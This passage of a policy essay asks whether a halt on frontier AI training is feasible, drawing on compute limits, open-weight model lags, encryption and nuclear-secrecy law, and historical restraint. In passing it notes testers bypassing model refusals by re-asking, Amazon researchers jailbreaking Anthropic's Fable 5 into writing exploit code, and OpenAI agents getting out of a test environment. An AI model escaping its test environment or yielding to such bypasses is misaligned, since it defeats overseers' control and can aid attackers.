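A halt on the largest training runs would stop the large investor but not the others. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today, better methods divide that requirement by g every year, and a law forbids training runs larger than T FLOP. The capability then comes within the limit after log(C/T) / log(g) years. If the requirement halves each year, a capability that now needs eight times the permitted compute becomes legal to build in three years, unless the government lowers the limit. Cheaper chips do not loosen a limit counted in FLOP, but they let more organisations afford a forbidden run, so inspectors have more places to watch.

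This is a serious problem for any halt that depends on a fixed limit, but it shows only that some development would get past a halt, not that a halt is impossible. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already criticised a habit of treating every pressure as unlimited, so that a delay which cannot last forever counts as no delay. She conceded that this might be an unfair account of how people reason, but her reply applies to anyone who does reason this way: "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities". A halt that held for only three years would still provide three years of delay. Progress in methods might also slow during a halt, because the companies that had to stop are among those that develop them.

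### What a halt in April 2023 would have changed

Models released since 2023 give some idea of how much progress a limit on training runs would have failed to stop. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates the training compute of some models. The table shows what would have happened to five later models if governments had banned any training run larger than GPT-4's in April 2023 and kept the limit there.

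| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Sets the limit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | No |
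| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | Yes |

A limit set at GPT-4's training compute would have stopped GPT-5 but allowed Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that is almost as capable. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but those for GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 are firmer, and the uncertainty ranges of those two models' scores do not overlap.

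That assumes Moonshot could still have built Kimi K2.5. There was no halt, so Moonshot could learn from nearly three years of larger models and the research that went into them. Under a halt, it might have reached the same point years later or not at all. The table therefore shows roughly the most that could have leaked by early 2026.

The letter's wording was "more powerful than GPT-4", so governments could also have limited capability directly. That would have ruled out both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, but it would have been harder to apply to models close to GPT-4's level. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, scored 128, two points above GPT-4. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so an inspector could not have said with any confidence whether Anthropic had broken the rule.

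Both versions assume a lasting halt. The six-month minimum that the signatories asked for would have ended around October 2023, probably before the next big training runs were due, so a pause of that length would have prevented very little by itself.

Any of these halts would have left GPT-4 on sale, LLaMA in circulation and criminals with the fraud tools that Tugendhat described that October. But a lasting limit on capability would have prevented the later models that worry his successors more. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Nobody had trained either model by the time of the Belfast speech, so neither was part of what had already escaped.

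### How far open-weight models trail

The amount of AI that nobody can take back keeps growing, at a rate that depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. The usual way to measure this lag is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it.

Open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability by about three to six months. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) calculates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's evaluators at CAISI found a slightly longer lag. They judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it appeared in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The newest figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka's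 *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures compare models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

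AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. By October 2026 the leading open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI places six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. If releasing GLM-5.3's weights proves to have been a mistake, Z.ai cannot correct it by withdrawing the model.

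The figures measure how far open-weight developers are behind leaders that are still advancing, so they don't show that these developers would overtake the leading companies within a few months if those companies stopped. Following is easier than leading, because a follower knows what is achievable and can sometimes use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for why British and American evaluators found the earlier Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models on hacking. If followers depend on leaders in this way, they would probably catch up with a halted frontier within a year and then slow down. Nobody knows by how much, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough to find out.

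### Irreversibility as a reason for caution

People who write about open-weight models start from irreversibility, as Tugendhat does, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. They therefore want developers to set a lower threshold for warning signs before releasing an open model than they would for a closed one. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so the argument does not come only from companies that sell closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also treats irreversibility as the reason everything a developer does before release matters more.

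A calculation shows why. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another month on a test that will reveal whether it is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, b the benefit of having a safe model a month sooner, and L the harm a dangerous one would do. Testing first is better when p is greater than b/(b + L). If the developer can withdraw the model, L is only the harm done before the withdrawal, perhaps ten times b, and waiting makes sense when the risk is above about 9%. If the developer has published the parameters, L includes all the harm anyone ever does with them. If that is a thousand times b, waiting makes sense when the risk is above about 0.1%. Real tests are never this conclusive, which reduces the value of waiting, but the threshold is still lower for a model that can't be withdrawn.

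Caution about releasing open weights also has drawbacks, because open weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims, let hospitals and governments keep their data at home, and spread power beyond a few companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one way to weigh a release, which is to consider its marginal risk, or how much it adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. This is sensible for any single release, but each new open-weight model makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison. A series of small, individually defensible steps could therefore lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start.

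Some experts sound much like Tugendhat here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the wide spread of open-weight models "inevitable" and urges society to prepare for it. Preparing is wise because the existing copies will not go away, but further releases are still a choice. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, which suggests that the government had the option of a ban and preferred not to use it.

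The case for caution is weaker for training, because a company can delete a model that it has kept to itself. It still applies to some extent, since LLaMA became public without Meta deciding to publish it, and OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment before anyone had released them. It applies most strongly to the AGI that Tugendhat had in mind in Belfast. If nobody could put such a system back in the bottle, people should be sure they can control it before anyone builds it. Tugendhat could reply that somebody will build it regardless, but his argument would then depend on his other premises instead of the genie comparison.

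## The comparison with laws against mathematics

Tugendhat's second premise was that people can no more stop AI than "write laws against maths". He did not say whether he thought such a law would be absurd, unenforceable or wrong. Opponents of AI regulation often use the comparison, and part of it is true.

### Why AI might be like mathematics

A finished model is a file of numbers, and anyone can read the main algorithms for training one in published papers. These algorithms consist mostly of multiplication and addition, with some calculus. On this view, a law against training a model is a law against doing certain calculations on your own computer.

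Ideas also cross borders easily. If a researcher posts a cheaper training method online, developers everywhere can have it the same day. To prevent this, a government would have to license scientific papers, read researchers' messages and prosecute people for explaining ideas to each other. A country that did this would no longer be free, and somebody abroad might discover the same method anyway.

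Defenders of the comparison also argue that limiting only hardware might not make a halt last. Algorithmic progress erodes any fixed limit on training runs, so a government might also have to restrict research into better methods, and much of that research is mathematics.

### Encryption

Governments have tried to restrict mathematics, or things very close to it. In the early 1990s the United States classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper with equations, as source code of less than four printed pages, and as instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for all three. Under later rules, "export" included putting code on the internet where a foreigner could read it. Those rules exempted printed code but not the same code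 on a floppy disk.

Bernstein had designed Snuffle partly to show that the rules were absurd. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short output of fixed length, and he showed how to build an encryption system out of a hash function. Anyone who tries to forbid one piece of mathematics while allowing closely related mathematics will face the same problem.

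Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, or censorship in advance. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and barred appeals to a court. The majority had "no doubt" that a licence to publish equations would face the same scrutiny.

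The victory for mathematics was only partial. The State Department had conceded in 1995 that its rules did not cover Bernstein's paper, so the remaining dispute was about code. The judges also did not decide whether the Constitution protects object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could do so. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the encryption suits, that governments can control intangible code.

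US export controls never stopped foreigners from learning cryptography. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread around the world while prosecutors were investigating him. But the controls did affect products, because a company that sells goods is much easier to regulate than a student with four pages of code. Until 2000, American companies commonly sold foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption.

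Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, faced the same issue in July 2017, when he announced a plan to give government agencies access to encrypted messages. A reporter asked whether the laws of mathematics would trump the laws of Australia. Turnbull replied that "the laws of mathematics are very commendable" but that the only law that applied in Australia was Australian law. Critics called this one of the "stupidest things" a politician had ever said, according to Newshub's *Laws of Australia trump mathematics* (2017).

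He then said, more sensibly, that he wanted to "secure [the companies'] assistance", according to the Independent. A law can't make a well-encrypted message readable without the key, but it can require a company to design its service so that somebody holds a key. Criminals might then steal that key. In December 2018 Australia's parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act, which lets agencies demand technical help from companies but doesn't let them demand a "systemic weakness" in the companies' products. WhatsApp and iMessage are still encrypted in Australia. The government could still regulate the companies, although mathematics limited what it could usefully demand of them.

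### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is probably the closest any democracy has come to a law against ideas. It restricted all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless officials decided to release it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government file.

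Secrecy protected the American monopoly only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb with help from spies in the wartime project. Britain followed in 1952. But the Act regulated objects as well as ideas, because it gave the federal government ownership of fissile material and of the plants that produced it in quantity.

The US government tested its power over ideas in 1979, when it sued to stop a magazine called The Progressive from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin blocked the technical parts under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which had replaced the original. He acknowledged that outsiders can work out secrets, noting that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life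 magazine. But he described how a French team in the late 1930s overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. An article that spared a country such mistakes could speed up its weapons programme.

The magazine argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren accepted that this might be true but answered that "time itself may be very important". He also weighed the serious infringement of press freedom if he wrongly blocked the article against the risk of helping to cause a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. Pause advocates reason about AI in much the same way.

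The defendants soon asked Warren to lift his order because the three key concepts were already public. He refused, but other newspapers then printed the information and the government dropped its case. The Progressive published the article in November, about eight months after Warren first blocked it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

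Warren had never thought that the article would be enough to make a bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of skilled scientists. He counted five countries with the weapon, 26 years after the first American test. The government failed to keep the basic design secret, and it has now been public for 47 years, but only India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. Arms treaties account for some of this, but so do the cost and difficulty of building the plants.

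### The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill, SB 1047, accused its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, of trying to regulate maths. The bill would have required developers of powerful models, and companies that provide the compute to train them, to adopt safeguards against critical harms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The comparison with mathematics fits poorly, because the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

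The slogan reflected a more serious objection, that the bill regulated how companies develop models and not the harms people cause by using them. Google, Meta and OpenAI raised this objection, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, Andrew Ng calls it a "fundamental mistake" to regulate the technology instead of its applications. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it, and punishing the people who misuse it leaves researchers free to work.

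Wiener replied that for some risks, jailing someone afterwards is too late. He denied "thought policing" and said the bill was about "doing a safety evaluation", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. He had also refused advocacy groups' request to require licences for training large models, because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train. So the bill would not have imposed a halt, and its sponsor opposed one of the usual means of enforcing one.

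Ng's approach works for fraud, where a court can punish the culprit and compensate the victim, but works badly for an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, or for an agent that escapes during testing, before it has any application. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had also misdescribed the bill in several ways, including which developers it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. Wiener said in a statement that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

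### What a limit on training would regulate

Copyright law applies to films and fraud law to bank balances, even when both are stored as numbers on a computer. The fact that a model is only numbers therefore does not show that it cannot be regulated. Existing laws govern what people do with the numbers, and a law on frontier training would likewise apply to acts and objects, such as buying chips, running a data centre or selling access to a model.

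A mathematician can write a proof with a pen. The algorithm for training a model also fits on paper, but the training itself does not. For most language models, the compute needed is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text and D is the number of fragments it processes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 17 trillion fragments therefore needs about 10²⁵ FLOP. A person doing one operation a second would take about 300 million billion years. Ten thousand of the best chips of 2023 could do it in about a month, but they would fill a large industrial site. The developer knows roughly how large N and D will be before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips.

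Legislators already use training compute to regulate AI. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

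California set a higher threshold in SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which Newsom signed a year after his veto. Since January 2026, the law has applied to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks of using their models internally, so some duties cover unreleased models.

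Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded the European threshold, but only Grok 4 exceeded the Californian one. Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high as GPT-5, was below both. The Commission can still designate a model below its threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above the threshold. Compute is therefore a crude measure of danger, but one that legislators can define and developers can calculate.

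Neither law forbids any training, and a company might hide a training run or misreport its size. Smuggling and tax evasion pose the same enforcement problem, which has little to do with mathematics. A ban on all AI research would resemble a law against mathematics, because it would cover people working with pen and paper. The comparison fits the 2023 letter less well, because the letter concerned a few companies with enormous computers.

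### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the US government's order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI developers. The executive order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

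On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. In response, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

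The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The company found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with those models and the Amazon report could check it.

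The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

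Lutnick cited one legal provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and another on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in the world was "without precedent", according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown.

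It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the parameters. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring it under export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the department might have cited the risk of distillation by foreign laboratories, but finds this argument weak. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The dispute was about what counts as an export and how far the department's powers went, and the government acted even though a model consists of mathematics.

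On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also caused more harmless requests to be refused. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

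The order worked within hours on Anthropic's closed models, but it could not restrict similar capabilities elsewhere. That same week, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code for anyone to download, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place", though it concedes that these models had not been shown to match Mythos and that some delay is worthwhile.

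The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice, despite what the executive order promised. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

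None of this stopped training. Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to stop developing new models, and the company trained its new filter while the order was in force. The letter came closest to restricting development by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Export law would also be a poor basis for a domestic halt, because an American company that trains a model in an American data centre exports nothing. Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Regulators would also have to know that a training run was happening, whereas Fable 5 was publicly on sale. The Commerce Department has used the same kind of letter to block sales of advanced chips to China, which affects training more directly.

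### Where the comparison holds

Governments cannot make people forget a method, and they have rarely kept one secret for long once outsiders tried to discover it. Restrictions on publishing also raise free-speech problems, at least in the United States. The reasoning in *Bernstein* would probably protect a paper on a new training method, and perhaps its source code, though the opinion was withdrawn and is not binding.

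Model parameters are a harder case. The judges protected source code because people write it for other people to read, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way. Parameters are more like object code, which the judges did not rule on. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether parameters are speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include free-speech protections either way.

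A limit on the size of training runs should be easier to defend than a limit on publishing. In *Bernstein* the Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. A city could misuse permits against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but they are not a system of censorship, because they apply to buildings in general. A limit on training would resemble a building permit because it would regulate what a company does with a large industrial site. But it would also single out one technology, and developers could argue that it restricts what their models express.

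The comparison becomes more accurate the longer a halt lasts. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and halves the limit every year to keep up with better training methods. After ten years the limit would be about 10²² FLOP, which a single server with eight of the best chips of 2023 could reach in about five weeks. Inspectors who began with a few industrial sites would then have to watch universities, small companies and some private homes. Unless the halt slowed progress in training methods, the government would also have to restrict research on those methods, which would come much closer to a law against maths.

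## Whether what is possible always gets built

Tugendhat's third premise was that "technology happens because it is possible". If that is true of frontier AI, a halt is pointless, because someone else will soon build whatever the halted developers do not. He supported the premise only by attributing it to Robert Oppenheimer, who probably never said it.

### The quotation and its source

The same six words appear in a New York Times profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published about three weeks before the Belfast speech. In *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, Metz (2023) recalls a 2019 dinner at which Altman compared OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In the NZ Herald's (2023) reprint, Altman "paraphrased" Oppenheimer with these words. Tugendhat or a speechwriter probably took them from the profile and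 presented them as Oppenheimer's own, though nobody has confirmed this.

The nearest line that Today in Science History attributes to Oppenheimer is that "the deep things in science are not found because they are useful" but because it was possible to find them. It comes from the front of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). This claim about science is much more plausible than Altman's version. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission with equipment that fitted on a table, but the bomb took about $2 billion, more than 100,000 workers and a decision by the US government to pay for it.

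Oppenheimer's career gives some support to both sides, because he thought scientists find it hard to resist a good idea but spent years trying to get governments to resist one. In 1946 he helped to write the American proposal that became the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He stopped objecting in 1951, when a better design appeared, and later said it was too "technically sweet" to argue with.

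*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear technology and AI, finds that researchers mostly treat the failed Baruch Plan as a warning, partly because rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. But the review also finds that a disruptive technology can make ambitious proposals politically possible for a short time.

Altman told Metz that AI would happen one way or another. According to the same profile, OpenAI's contracts with investors let its board shut the technology down at any time. Both can be true if Altman meant that someone else would build AI if OpenAI stopped, but then his claim is about competitors rather than what is possible.

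Tugendhat also invoked King Canute. In Henry of Huntingdon's twelfth-century chronicle, the tide wets Canute's feet, and he concludes that the power of kings is worthless beside God's. The story supports Tugendhat's point that rulers cannot stop a tide, but AI development, unlike a tide, needs investors.

### Strong and weak inevitability

Technological inevitability is the idea that a technology will come into existence whatever people decide. In its strong form, people build every technology soon after it becomes feasible. In its weak form, they eventually build the useful ones, unless technological development as a whole stops.

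Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, defends something close to the strong form of this claim. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes its view that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless of what anyone chooses. Mechanize's evidence is that separate societies often invent the same things. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, currency and professional armies, although they had developed apart from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years.

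Drago's counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico and Central America made wheeled toys but never wheeled carts, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart, but people can push a handcart, so the lack of animals doesn't fully explain why they built none.

Penicillin is a better counterexample, because nobody doubts that it was useful. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that the world "barely pursues any technologies".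 That is an exaggeration if she means valuable ones, but it is false that whatever is possible always gets built.

The weak form is harder to refute. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a version he calls the technological completion conjecture: people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. If they neglect one route to a capability, general progress will eventually open another or make the neglected one easy enough to need little effort.

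The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability were too difficult to reach however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did. Bostrom sets no date for when capabilities will be developed, and he does not assume that people will use them. He thinks the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place at the time. Someone who accepts the conjecture can therefore still want a pause, so that alignment methods arrive before superintelligence.

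The weak form implies little about timing, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each year there is a fixed probability h that somebody builds a technology. The chance that nobody has built it after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, and the average wait is 1/h years. If h is 50%, the average wait is two years, and somebody will almost certainly have built it within ten. If a halt reduces h to 5%, the average wait is 20 years, and there is a 60% chance that nobody has built it after ten. Somebody builds it eventually in both cases, so the weak form is true in both, but the halt delays it by 18 years on average. Tugendhat needed something close to the strong form to show that such a halt is futile.

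In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition pushes societies towards the same technologies, which would support part of the strong form. A state that refuses a useful weapon may lose a war to one that accepts it, and a company that refuses a cheaper process may go bankrupt. The survivors are those that adopted the technology, whatever they thought of it. The argument works best over long periods and large areas, so a historian studying one laboratory may see free choices even though a trend is visible over several centuries.

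Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted firearms while the country was mostly closed to foreigners and at peace. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon bought modern guns. Competition ended the restraint, as Dafoe's theory would predict, but only after about 250 years.

The theory also applies only to technologies that give their owners an advantage. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, building one is as pointless as building any other useless machine, and no deep economic force favours it. This argument is correct but incomplete, because a developer may be wrong about the danger, and every model before the fatal one may be very profitable.

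### Six attempts at restraint

People tend to forget many examples of restraint. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control in the Vietnam War, radiological "death dust" and a Soviet forerunner of the internet, among others. He also includes AI, because in the early 1990s the US military's research agency cut short a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Maas has collected about 160 candidate examples, though he says many need much more investigation.

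Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, since abandoned projects leave few records and people later assume they could never have worked. That is a fair point, but the lists can also overstate restraint. Some projects on his list ended because they were expensive or worked badly, so they are weak evidence of whether people can give up something they want. A restraint that has lasted 50 years may also fail next year. The following six cases are more useful because in each one people tried to stop something, at least partly out of fear of what it would do.

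**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975, at Asilomar in California, about 150 people agreed to replace the pause with safety rules based on each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health made its version a condition of funding in 1976 and later relaxed it as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 a company was selling insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause worked, but it lasted only months, and the scientists had good reason to expect to resume their work soon.

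When the cloning of Dolly the sheep became public in February 1997, governments began to ban the cloning of people. Britain passed its ban in 2001, but the UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in January 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason.

Germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, has a slightly worse record of restraint. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make babies with the technique before questions of safety and public consent were settled. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other scientist is known to have repeated the experiment, although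 several American start-ups said in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued these technologies, even though they might gain an edge from them and have no binding global agreement against them.

**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth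 only in 1992. This is the worst failure of the six, because one of the two most powerful parties cheated for almost 20 years. But the United States did not restart its programme, even though it suspected the Soviets of cheating, and most other countries never had one.

**Nuclear weapons.** In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. American and Soviet protection of allies mattered at least as much as the treaty. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

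About seven in ten of the states on his list never got the bomb, if South Africa is counted with the nine that have it. That figure somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, since a few of those states did little more than think about building one. Restraint also worked much better on latecomers than on the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. But even they left some weapons unbuilt, including a bomb planned by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

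**Gain-of-function research.** In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for about half of them. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such experiments. The pause held where it applied, but it did not cover privately funded research or research in other countries. President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

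In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody try to make the bacteria unless new evidence showed that this would be safe. Nobody is known to have made a mirror cell, but the scientists thought it would take at least a decade, so it is too early to know whether researchers will follow the recommendation.

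### What made restraint hold

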